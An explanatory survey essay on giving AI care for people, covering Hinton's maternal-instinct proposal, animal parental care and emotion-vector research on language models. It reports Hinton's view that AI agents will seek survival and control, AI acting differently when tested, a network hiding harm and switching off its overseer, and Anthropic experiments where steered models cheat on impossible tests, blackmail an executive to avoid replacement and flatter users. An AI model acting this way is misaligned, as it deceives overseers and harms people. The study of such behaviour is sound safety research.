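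A powerful machine with only sympathy reward would try to fill the world with pleasure by any means, perhaps by "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips". Byrnes would therefore add approval reward. He argues that there should be a level at which sympathy matters without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what it is.

Wanting approval is also dangerous, because a machine might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes also worries that human honesty depends on some chance of getting caught, which would disappear for a machine far more powerful than people. His own best reply is that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. He concludes that this kind of pride could survive a large difference in power, but only in the right setup.

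The machine would also have to care about the right beings. Otherwise it might ignore people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A reader added that its concern might shrink with distance, leaving it devoted to one nation's security and nearly indifferent to everyone else.

Byrnes would leave out spite by locking the friend-or-enemy setting on "friend" for everyone. But a machine that reads people's emotions through its own may have to experience spite to recognise it, so he might need to include a little, perhaps only during training. The reader who raised the problem of distance also doubted that the friendly half could be separated from the hostile half at all, since whatever produces allies tends to produce enemies too. Locking the setting would also remove the protection against exploiters.

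Byrnes considers two ways to make a machine honest. In the first, it picks up the values of people it admires, but it may learn to seem honest, since that is what earns their approval. He prefers the second, in which the machine innately dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. It would come to admire people who share what they understand, and then take pride in doing the same. He would ask it to work out the dangers of advanced AI and tell people the truth, however unwelcome. Although he writes "I hate it and expect it to fail", this is his favourite plan because the alternatives seem even worse.

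One reason is a dilemma about when to stop teaching. Suppose programmers label situations as good or bad, and the machine learns to react accordingly. If they never stop, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they do stop, the machine's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards continuing to teach, since human values also keep changing. He plans next to study how inherited differences in people's drives lead some to respect other people's wishes and some to ignore them.

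## Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposes giving AI one instinct, a mother's care for her baby, whereas Byrnes would copy a range of the instincts that people have towards one another. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could arrive within 20 years.

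### What Hinton has proposed since August 2025

Hinton made the proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes his prediction that clever AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He concluded that people could not keep such agents submissive and that developers should instead make them care about people. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

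*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes him as answering "Not really" when asked that November whether work on the idea had begun. He added that AI would have to care about people more than about itself. At a Toronto conference in spring 2026, he proposed that caring AIs also protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so the proposal is his plan in case someone builds it anyway.

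In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton discussed AI that can rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. He also warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests, in which an AI notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour to pass. This is also a problem for his proposal, because an AI could pass a test of caring in the same way.

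### The argument step by step

Hinton's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI much more capable than people will not stay submissive.
2. A less capable being can still guide a more capable one that cares about it, as a baby guides its mother by crying.
3. An AI that cares about people will not want to remove its care, because it can foresee that people would suffer.

The claim about submission extends Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. The claim is plausible for agents that pursue lasting goals, but it describes a tendency that a designer might find a way to counter.

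The claim that an AI that cares about people would choose to keep caring depends on how strongly it cares. Suppose an AI values people's welfare at *c* times its own, and deleting its care would give it freedom worth 10 units but reduce people's welfare by 40. It makes the decision with its current values, so it keeps its care if 40*c* > 10, or *c* > 1/4. If the freedom were worth 100 units, *c* would have to be above 2.5. Weak care may therefore not last, which supports Hinton's demand that AI care more about people than about itself.

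By the same reasoning, an AI that had mistakenly learned to value people's smiles instead of their welfare would defend that value just as firmly. Hinton's argument explains why care for people might last once an AI has it, but not how to instill it.

### How mammals come to care for their young

Virgin female rats usually avoid newborn pups. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that virgins kept with pups began to retrieve them, lick them and crouch over them, typically after four to seven days, and that males did the same. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Rosenblatt transfused virgins with blood from rats that had just given birth, and the virgins began caring for pups after 14.5 hours on average. The hormones of pregnancy and birth thus prepare a rat to care for pups sooner, though contact alone can produce the same behaviour.

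Some of this preparation happens in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Liu and colleagues found neurons that make isolated mice seek company. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied neurons there that contain a signalling molecule called galanin. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but when the researchers switched these neurons on with light, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. When the researchers destroyed the neurons, mice of both sexes became much worse parents. In 2023 Johannes Kohl's laboratory in London found that two hormones of pregnancy, oestradiol and progesterone, act on the same neurons and make them respond more strongly and more selectively to pups.

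A mouse pup that has rolled out of the nest gives high-pitched calls, which cue its mother to find it and carry it back. A virgin female with no experience of pups often ignores it. In 2015 Bianca Marlin, Robert Froemke and their colleagues found that oxytocin helped virgins living with a mother and her litter start retrieving pups sooner, partly by changing how the hearing area of the brain responded to the calls.

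These experiments support Hinton on one point. A virgin male that attacks a pup can perceive it but lacks a motive to care for it, and switching on a few neurons makes him groom it without teaching him anything about pups. But the experiments also show that a baby has little control over an animal whose brain is not ready to respond. In mammals, evolution, hormones and experience make the brain ready. Developers would have to do this for AI, and Hinton's comparison doesn't include a method for doing so.

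### Care that is selective, conditional and temporary

Maternal care is often selective. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of giving birth, and then butts away other lambs that try to suckle. An AI with this kind of care might look after only its owner.

Mothers also withdraw care. Hamsters often eat some of their newborn pups, and in 1977 Bennett Galef and a colleague found that they ate more when the experimenters added pups to the litter. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has collected many cases of human mothers abandoning newborns when food or help was short. Mammals are most likely to stop caring for their young when resources are scarce, which is also when people would most need care from an AI.

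Even in good conditions, care fades as the young grow up. In 2001 Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and their colleagues let mother rats choose between a place they associated with pups and a place they associated with cocaine. Eight days after giving birth, the mothers tended to prefer the place they associated with pups, but by day 16 they tended to prefer the one they associated with cocaine.

Trivers explained in 1974 why a mother and her young should disagree about when care ends. Suppose another week of milk helps a pup by *B* and harms its future full siblings by *C*. The mother is equally related to all her young, so natural selection favours her continuing only while *B* > *C*. The pup shares on average half its genes with a full sibling, so it gains as long as *B* > *C*/2. If *B* is 2 and *C* is 3, the pup gains from the extra milk, but the mother does better to refuse it. Maternal care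 therefore did not evolve to put one baby's interests above everything else.

An AI might be able to care for people even though they are not its kin. Kinship explains why care evolved, but the carer responds only to cues. A reed warbler will exhaust itself feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. In 1998 Nicholas Davies and his colleagues showed that the chick manages this partly by calling as fast as a whole brood of warblers. The right cues can therefore lead an animal to care for an unrelated one, even to its own detriment. Unlike the warbler, though, Hinton's AI could inspect its own instincts, and it would have to approve of what it found.

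A designer could try to give an AI maternal instincts without the choosiness, the withdrawal and the fading. But the AI would then be modelled on an idealised mother, so the success of real mothers would be weaker evidence that the approach works.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in August 2025 that Hinton's proposal was a simpler version of "objective-driven AI", which LeCun had advocated for years. In LeCun's design, an agent uses a model of the world to predict where each possible plan would lead. A fixed part of the program gives each predicted outcome penalties for failing at the task and for breaking guardrails, and the agent carries out the plan with the lowest total penalty. LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails and compared them to the instincts of animals. He also pointed out that parental instinct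 leads people and many animals to look after helpless young of other species.

Hinton and LeCun both want care to be one of the machine's goals, but they disagree about whether it would stay submissive to humans. Hinton thinks a superintelligence will not, while LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. If the scoring really is fixed, the agent has no separate desire that could work against it. But someone still has to express empathy as a number, and the agent has to predict correctly who would be hurt. The two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict, for example when an owner orders the agent to harm someone else, and listing them does not establish which takes priority.

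### Whether care needs a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology involved in caring. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of his view, human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. A reply in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that a maternal AI is implausible but says that biochemistry is only part of the issue. The reply argues that emotional intelligence cannot be mechanised, partly because a simulated emotion is strategic.

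Thagard is clearly right about how maternal care works in mammals. Whether a machine would need to work the same way depends on what the hormones contribute. If they matter because they change what an animal finds rewarding, a program can have a counterpart, and Yoshida and Man's coupled agents fed their partners without any hormones. But if hormones matter because they produce a feeling, and care is genuine only with that feeling, those agents do not care at all. Hinton would reject even this second argument against machine care. TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026), the announcement of a lecture he was due to give in Vienna that October, says he would argue that AIs can have subjective experiences much as people do.

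For safety, the worry that an AI's caring behavior is strategic matters more than its lack of the chemistry involved in maternal care, because an AI could act caring just to earn reward, whether or not it has feelings.

### Why a mother, and for how long

Dupré objects that the idea of a maternal instinct is itself doubtful. Many women do not bond with their baby at once, and research finds that mothers often learn to bond over time. Critics trace the popular idea largely to men with a fixed picture of what a mother should be. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and self-sacrificing. The article adds that the real divide is about power, since a few companies decide whom the machines will serve.

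The animal evidence supports much of this. Male rats can learn to care for pups, male and female mice use the same preoptic neurons for this, and both prairie vole parents look after their young. "Parental" would be a better word, and using it wouldn't weaken the proposal. The evidence shows that learning is part of parental care, but not that instinct is a myth, because hormones speed up care in rats. Hinton himself mentioned that mothers also feel social pressure to look after their babies.

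A harder objection is that the proposal puts people in the position of the baby. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at Ai4, disagreed with Hinton's framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby can get its mother up by crying, but she decides whether it gets milk, medicine or a bath, so it has much less control over her than most people want over a powerful machine. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He has also said that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. He sees this as an advantage of the idea, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to be able to correct a mistaken machine.

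Children also grow up and take over their own decisions, whereas Hinton expects people to remain permanently less capable than AI. He can answer that a superintelligence will take control anyway, so people can only choose whether it cares about them. That answer depends on his claim that AI will not stay submissive to people. If developers can build capable systems that accept correction, people would be giving up their independence unnecessarily.

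*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles in Hinton's proposal, making people the parents. It predicts that AI systems raised with support for their autonomy will deceive people and exploit flaws in their rewards less often. Developers could test this prediction. The approach would leave people in charge at the start, but a parent's control ends when the child grows up.

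### Attempts to build it

In April 2026 the company Zenodelic.ai announced a "Maternal Care Architecture" for language models. Its press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), describes a design that places strong attachments to human welfare and user safety at the core of a model's representation of itself. It says the design is ready for testing on Anthropic's Claude Mythos but reports no test.

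Balogh's preprint of November 2026 reports experiments on small networks in a simulated world, not on a language model. He argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so one network, the "mother", trains another, the "child". In the main simulation, people get thirsty and the child has two steps to bring them water, which may be poisoned. Serving clean water earns it 3 points of thanks, and doing its own task earns a separate reward. If the child proposes something harmful, the mother stops it and does the right thing instead. The child learns to score actions by how acceptable they are for the other person, and the mother then leaves.

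Balogh first shows why a simple penalty for harm is not enough. With a penalty of 100, the child prefers its own task once the reward for that task exceeds 103, and a larger penalty only raises the threshold. He therefore uses a veto. The child may choose only among actions that score at least one half or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It uses its own reward only to choose among the actions that remain.

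The first full test failed under criteria that Balogh had set in advance. He blames two badly chosen criteria, but one of the five runs also caused avoidable harm. In that run, the child put off replacing poisoned water. The delay hurt nobody at the time, but one step later there was no safe way to help. Balogh then trained networks to judge what each action would make possible afterwards, and added a rule that rejects any further learning that would blur these judgements. These networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, some in a second simulation about harmful words. However, Balogh had supplied the definition of harm, the rules of both simulations and a complete list of the situations that matter, none of which anyone has for the real world.

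In another experiment, Balogh gave the child a way to hide what it had done. A child that had learned about harm from reports hid its actions on almost every step, and its real rate of harm was 0.264 per step while the reported rate was zero. A child that judged harm by the other person's actual condition kept the rate at about 0.012, which was unavoidable in that world. A machine that learned to care from people's satisfaction ratings would be more like the child that learned from reports.

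The veto probably does not amount to maternal care. Hinton's mother gets up because the crying matters to her, whereas Balogh's child would often rather continue its own task but cannot, which makes the veto closer to LeCun's guardrails than to an instinct. The veto also does not protect the mother. When Balogh let the child switch the mother off during training, the child gained more reward by doing so whenever the thanks were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. The experiments also do not test Hinton's claim that a caring AI would choose to keep its care, because Balogh locked the veto and its update rule so that the child could not remove them.

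## Emotion representations in language models

Unlike Balogh's small networks, most AI systems people use are language models, programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A language model has no hunger and had no infancy, but nearly all the text it learns from comes from people who had both. Predicting what they write next takes some grasp of how they feel, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model might therefore acquire something that works like an emotion without having an underlying need.

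After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary by the AI company Anthropic of its own research, compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

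### Finding emotion vectors

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading Anthropic model.

Researchers listed 171 emotion words and had a language model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. The stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue without naming it. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the results across its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also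 removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 2 and 5 in stories about calm, and 3 and 3 over all the stories, so the calm vector is (−1, 2). Activations of 2 and 6 score −1 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 10 along this vector, and activations of 4 and 2 score 0, so the concept of calm is more active in the first case. Researchers can also add some of the vector to the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. Adding half of the vector changes activations of 3 and 3 to 2.5 and 4. Subtracting the vector suppresses the concept of calm.

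To test whether the vectors had picked up emotion or only emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog of fourteen years had died that morning. The matching vectors responded. In another test, they changed only the amount of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. In one version the user felt great and wanted more of the drug, but the "terrified" vector was still more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so it was evidently tracking the danger rather than the user's mood.

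### What the model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

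The researchers then steered the model as it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand.

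So the vectors do more than represent emotion in a text. But the researchers added them to the words that described the activity, which may have made the activity itself seem pleasant or hostile. That is different from putting the model in a good or bad mood, though it is fairly close to how people choose. In Byrnes's model, too, people are drawn to a thought or put off by it partly because of the feeling that comes with it.

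### Warmth and flattery

The "loving" vector is the most relevant to motivation towards people. It was active in all 12 scenarios that suggested an emotion. In eight further conversations, where a caring assistant would not be expected to share the user's emotion, its activation rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model seems to prepare a warm reply whatever the user's mood.

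Making the model warmer did not always help the user. In one message, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness. Steering toward "loving" made it call the paintings a "profound gift" and encourage the delusion, while steering away from "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly than usual.

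The researchers' test of flattery showed the same trade-off. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and subtracting them made it harsher. The "loving" vector therefore seems closer to a wish to please than to a concern for how someone's life goes. In Byrnes's terms, it carries the risks of both sympathy and approval. It would also be a poor model for Hinton's proposal, since a good mother doesn't agree with everything her child says.

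### Cheating and blackmail

Some of the strongest results concern "desperate" and "calm". In seven programming tasks, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up lists of numbers impossibly fast. It could report that this was impossible, or it could use a shortcut formula that worked on the test lists because they happened to follow a regular pattern. A function that uses the shortcut passes the tests but gives wrong answers on other lists.

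In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released one recognised too readily that it was being tested. For the same reason, the released model's low rate of blackmail is weak evidence of what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

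| | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmail in one scenario | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The vector used to get these results was only 5% as large as the model's typical activations. At twice that strength, the cheating rate across all seven tasks ranged from about 5% with the "desperate" vector subtracted to about 70% with it added.

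The columns with "desperate" subtracted show a removal experiment, which is difficult to do in animals. The misbehaviour stopped even though the instructions and facts stayed the same. Steering probably did not just disrupt the model, since adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. Pleasantness alone does not explain the results, because adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. This resembles the inverted U in rats, where helping peaks at moderate distress, although here the behaviour that peaked was harmful.

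When the researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning. It also cautions that training a model not to express emotions may only teach it to hide them.

### Why an emotion vector is not a drive

The activity of the "desperate" vector looks like a drive. In one of the programming tasks, it rose after each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. In a long coding session, it rose when the model noted how much of its token budget it had used.

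The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector tracks the child's fear. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, since both worked just as well for two invented characters.

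The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state. They trained a detector on dialogues that included characters who were hiding an emotion or talking about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They therefore report no evidence that persistent activity in the model represents a lasting emotion.

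Earlier events can affect later replies because a language model can use the preceding text each time it produces a token. When a user described an anniversary party, the activation of the "happy" vector just before the reply differed depending on whether the user had first said their marriage was going well or badly. The model may reconstruct the relevant emotion when needed rather than maintaining a lasting one, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this difference matters.

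It does matter for a drive, because an animal stays hungry even if it forgets when it last ate. The model's "desperation" would presumably disappear if someone deleted the failed attempts from its text. The model also has a vector for "lonely", but no variable like the one that tracks loneliness in Kismet. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model comes to want company while nobody is writing to it, as an isolated mouse does.

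Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", humanlike patterns of expression and behaviour caused by representations of emotion concepts. They state that this does not imply subjective experience. Luo Lab, a neurobiology group at Stanford, writes in its commentary *How Emotions Affect LLMs* that it is debatable whether such computations can teach us about computations in biological brains.

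### Other models and doubts about the method

The company that makes the model ran the study and released neither the code nor the stories. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first part of the study with Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model that anyone can download. He used the version that had only been pretrained, so any emotion vectors in it could not have come from training to act as an assistant.

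Hollowell reproduced many of the original results in Gemma. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main difference between the vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude). A second difference matched ratings of how intense each emotion is, but only with the full set of 171 words and only in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The replicated results support the idea that models learn emotion concepts from human text. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the new stories too, and Hollowell did not use steering to test whether the vectors affect what Gemma does.

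He also found that the vectors are poor at picking out the exact words that convey an emotion. He searched 47,274 documents for the token that activated each vector most. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Random directions did worse, and every vector responded more to stories about its own emotion than to ordinary text. The vectors therefore identify emotional passages reasonably well, but a spike on a single word is weak evidence that the word conveys the emotion. This is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's word-by-word illustrations, but not about the steering results, which don't depend on them.

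Much of the structure is also present before the model processes the text. Hollowell found that the fixed codes Gemma assigns to words have a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected such a result and treat the structure of the vectors only as a check. A sensible arrangement of emotion words is therefore weak evidence of an emotion, and the case for one depends on what happens when researchers change the vectors.

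*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the output of other models at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering also had some odd effects, making Qwen models produce Chinese words and a Gemma model produce emoji.

### Emotion and cooperation in games

Work from 2025 mostly relied on what models report about their own emotions. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), agents based on several models could punish someone who had divided money unfairly. Agents that punished reported more negative and more intense emotions than those that did not, as people do. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V3, GPT and LLaMA models and small for Qwen-2.5. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 agents based on GPT-3.5-turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1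 with 1,017 people in a similar game, and argues that the models prioritize emotion over cost when they punish. Newer models have superseded all of these. More importantly, a model trained on many stories about angry people punishing cheats could reproduce both the anger and the punishment without the anger causing the punishment.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested causation directly. They extracted vectors for six emotions from people's descriptions of real events and used them to steer 23 small models playing games that included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They also steered the models with random vectors. The table shows results for five of the models when they reasoned before answering. A shift of 1 is a move from one end of the possible choices to the other.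 In the last two columns, shifts are positive if they go in the direction that research on people would predict and negative if they go the other way.

| Model | Shift, emotion vectors | Shift, random vectors | Humanlike shift, emotion vectors | Humanlike shift, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
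| Phi-4 4B | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Random vectors changed the models' choices as much as emotion vectors did, so most of the change came from disturbing the model rather than from emotion. The only evidence for an effect of emotion is the direction of the change, and it is weak. The humanlike shift exceeded 0.3 in several models when they decided whether to accept an ultimatum offer, but it never exceeded 0.11 in the prisoner's dilemma. Reasoning did not correct for the disturbance, since 18 of the 23 models shifted more when they reasoned first.

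These models are far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the vectors probably did not always produce the intended emotion. When Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 models and asked them how they felt, the "fear" vector never made fear the leading answer at strengths close to those used in the games.

Vectors for generosity have much clearer effects. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took one from a dictator game and added it to the model in a trust game, where the average investment rose from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%. Subtracting it cut the investment to 2.8%. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an "altruism" vector raised the average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, though strong steering sometimes made a model's choice inconsistent with the reason it gave. A vector that represents generous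 behaviour would be expected to increase it, so these results do not show that fondness, guilt or any other emotion lies behind the behaviour.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide the most direct evidence against emotion as the explanation. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The documents described the typical user as wanting to help others for one copy and to exploit them for another. Each copy then had $10 in a trust game and saw a record of ten exchanges in which its partner had exploited other players. The copy trained on documents about helpful users still sent $4.30 on average, while the one trained on documents about exploitative users sent 8 cents. The second copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so its distrust was specific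 to people.

Distrust also carried over to a task that required cooperation. Five agents shared a simulated lake and could keep its stock of fish stable if each took a fair share. Groups of the original model lasted the full 12 months. None of the 15 groups with one agent trained on exploitative users lasted that long, compared with 14 of the 15 groups with one agent trained on helpful users. The agent trained on exploitative users always planned to mislead the others in its first month.

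Kumar and colleagues then steered the models with a combination of negative emotion vectors. Shifting this combination by four times the difference between the two copies changed the amount sent by at most 13 cents, though stronger steering changed it more. Training on stories of undeserved misfortune, which are just as gloomy but blame no one, did not produce the same suspicion of users. In this model, what it had learned about people therefore mattered far more than negative emotion, which favours the intellect-based account. But the researchers had set out to change its beliefs, and one combined measure of negative emotion could miss a specific emotion such as resentment.

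### Motivation or a portrayal of it

A portrayed motive is one that a model attributes to the character it is writing, while an operative motive is one that affects what the system does. The two are easy to separate in a novel, because its characters cannot act in the real world. A language model that writes the part of an assistant can send emails and run code, so a portrayed motive can become operative. Sofroniew and colleagues reasonably argue that emotion vectors can cause harm even if they are part of simulating a character. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector affected whether the model cheated.

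Emotion concepts also seem to be connected to what models learn to pursue. Hollowell describes work by Han and others that found a direction in a model's activity that tracked reward. This direction lined up almost exactly with the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Part of it already existed after pretraining alone, and later training used it.

None of this yet amounts to motivation towards people. The "loving" vector changes how warmly the model answers and how readily it agrees, but the flattery test did not measure whether the model would give anything up for the user. A portrayed motive may also last only as long as the model plays that character. Harlow's infant monkeys still responded to their cloth mother after six months apart, whereas new documents about users were enough to make a copy of Qwen3-32B deceive its partners. The evidence supports a learned portrayal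 that affects behaviour, but it cannot yet show whether the model has any concern for people that would persist through a change of character.

An experiment could begin to separate these possibilities. A model would choose between finishing a task that its training rewards and stopping to help someone, first as the usual assistant and then as a character with no reputation for kindness. Researchers would subtract the "loving" and "compassionate" vectors from the model's activations and compare the effect with that of subtracting random vectors of the same size. They would also check that the model could still say what the person needed and do other work of the same difficulty. If subtracting the two emotion vectors made both characters help less, and subtracting random vectors did not, the model's concern for people would be more than part of the assistant's role.
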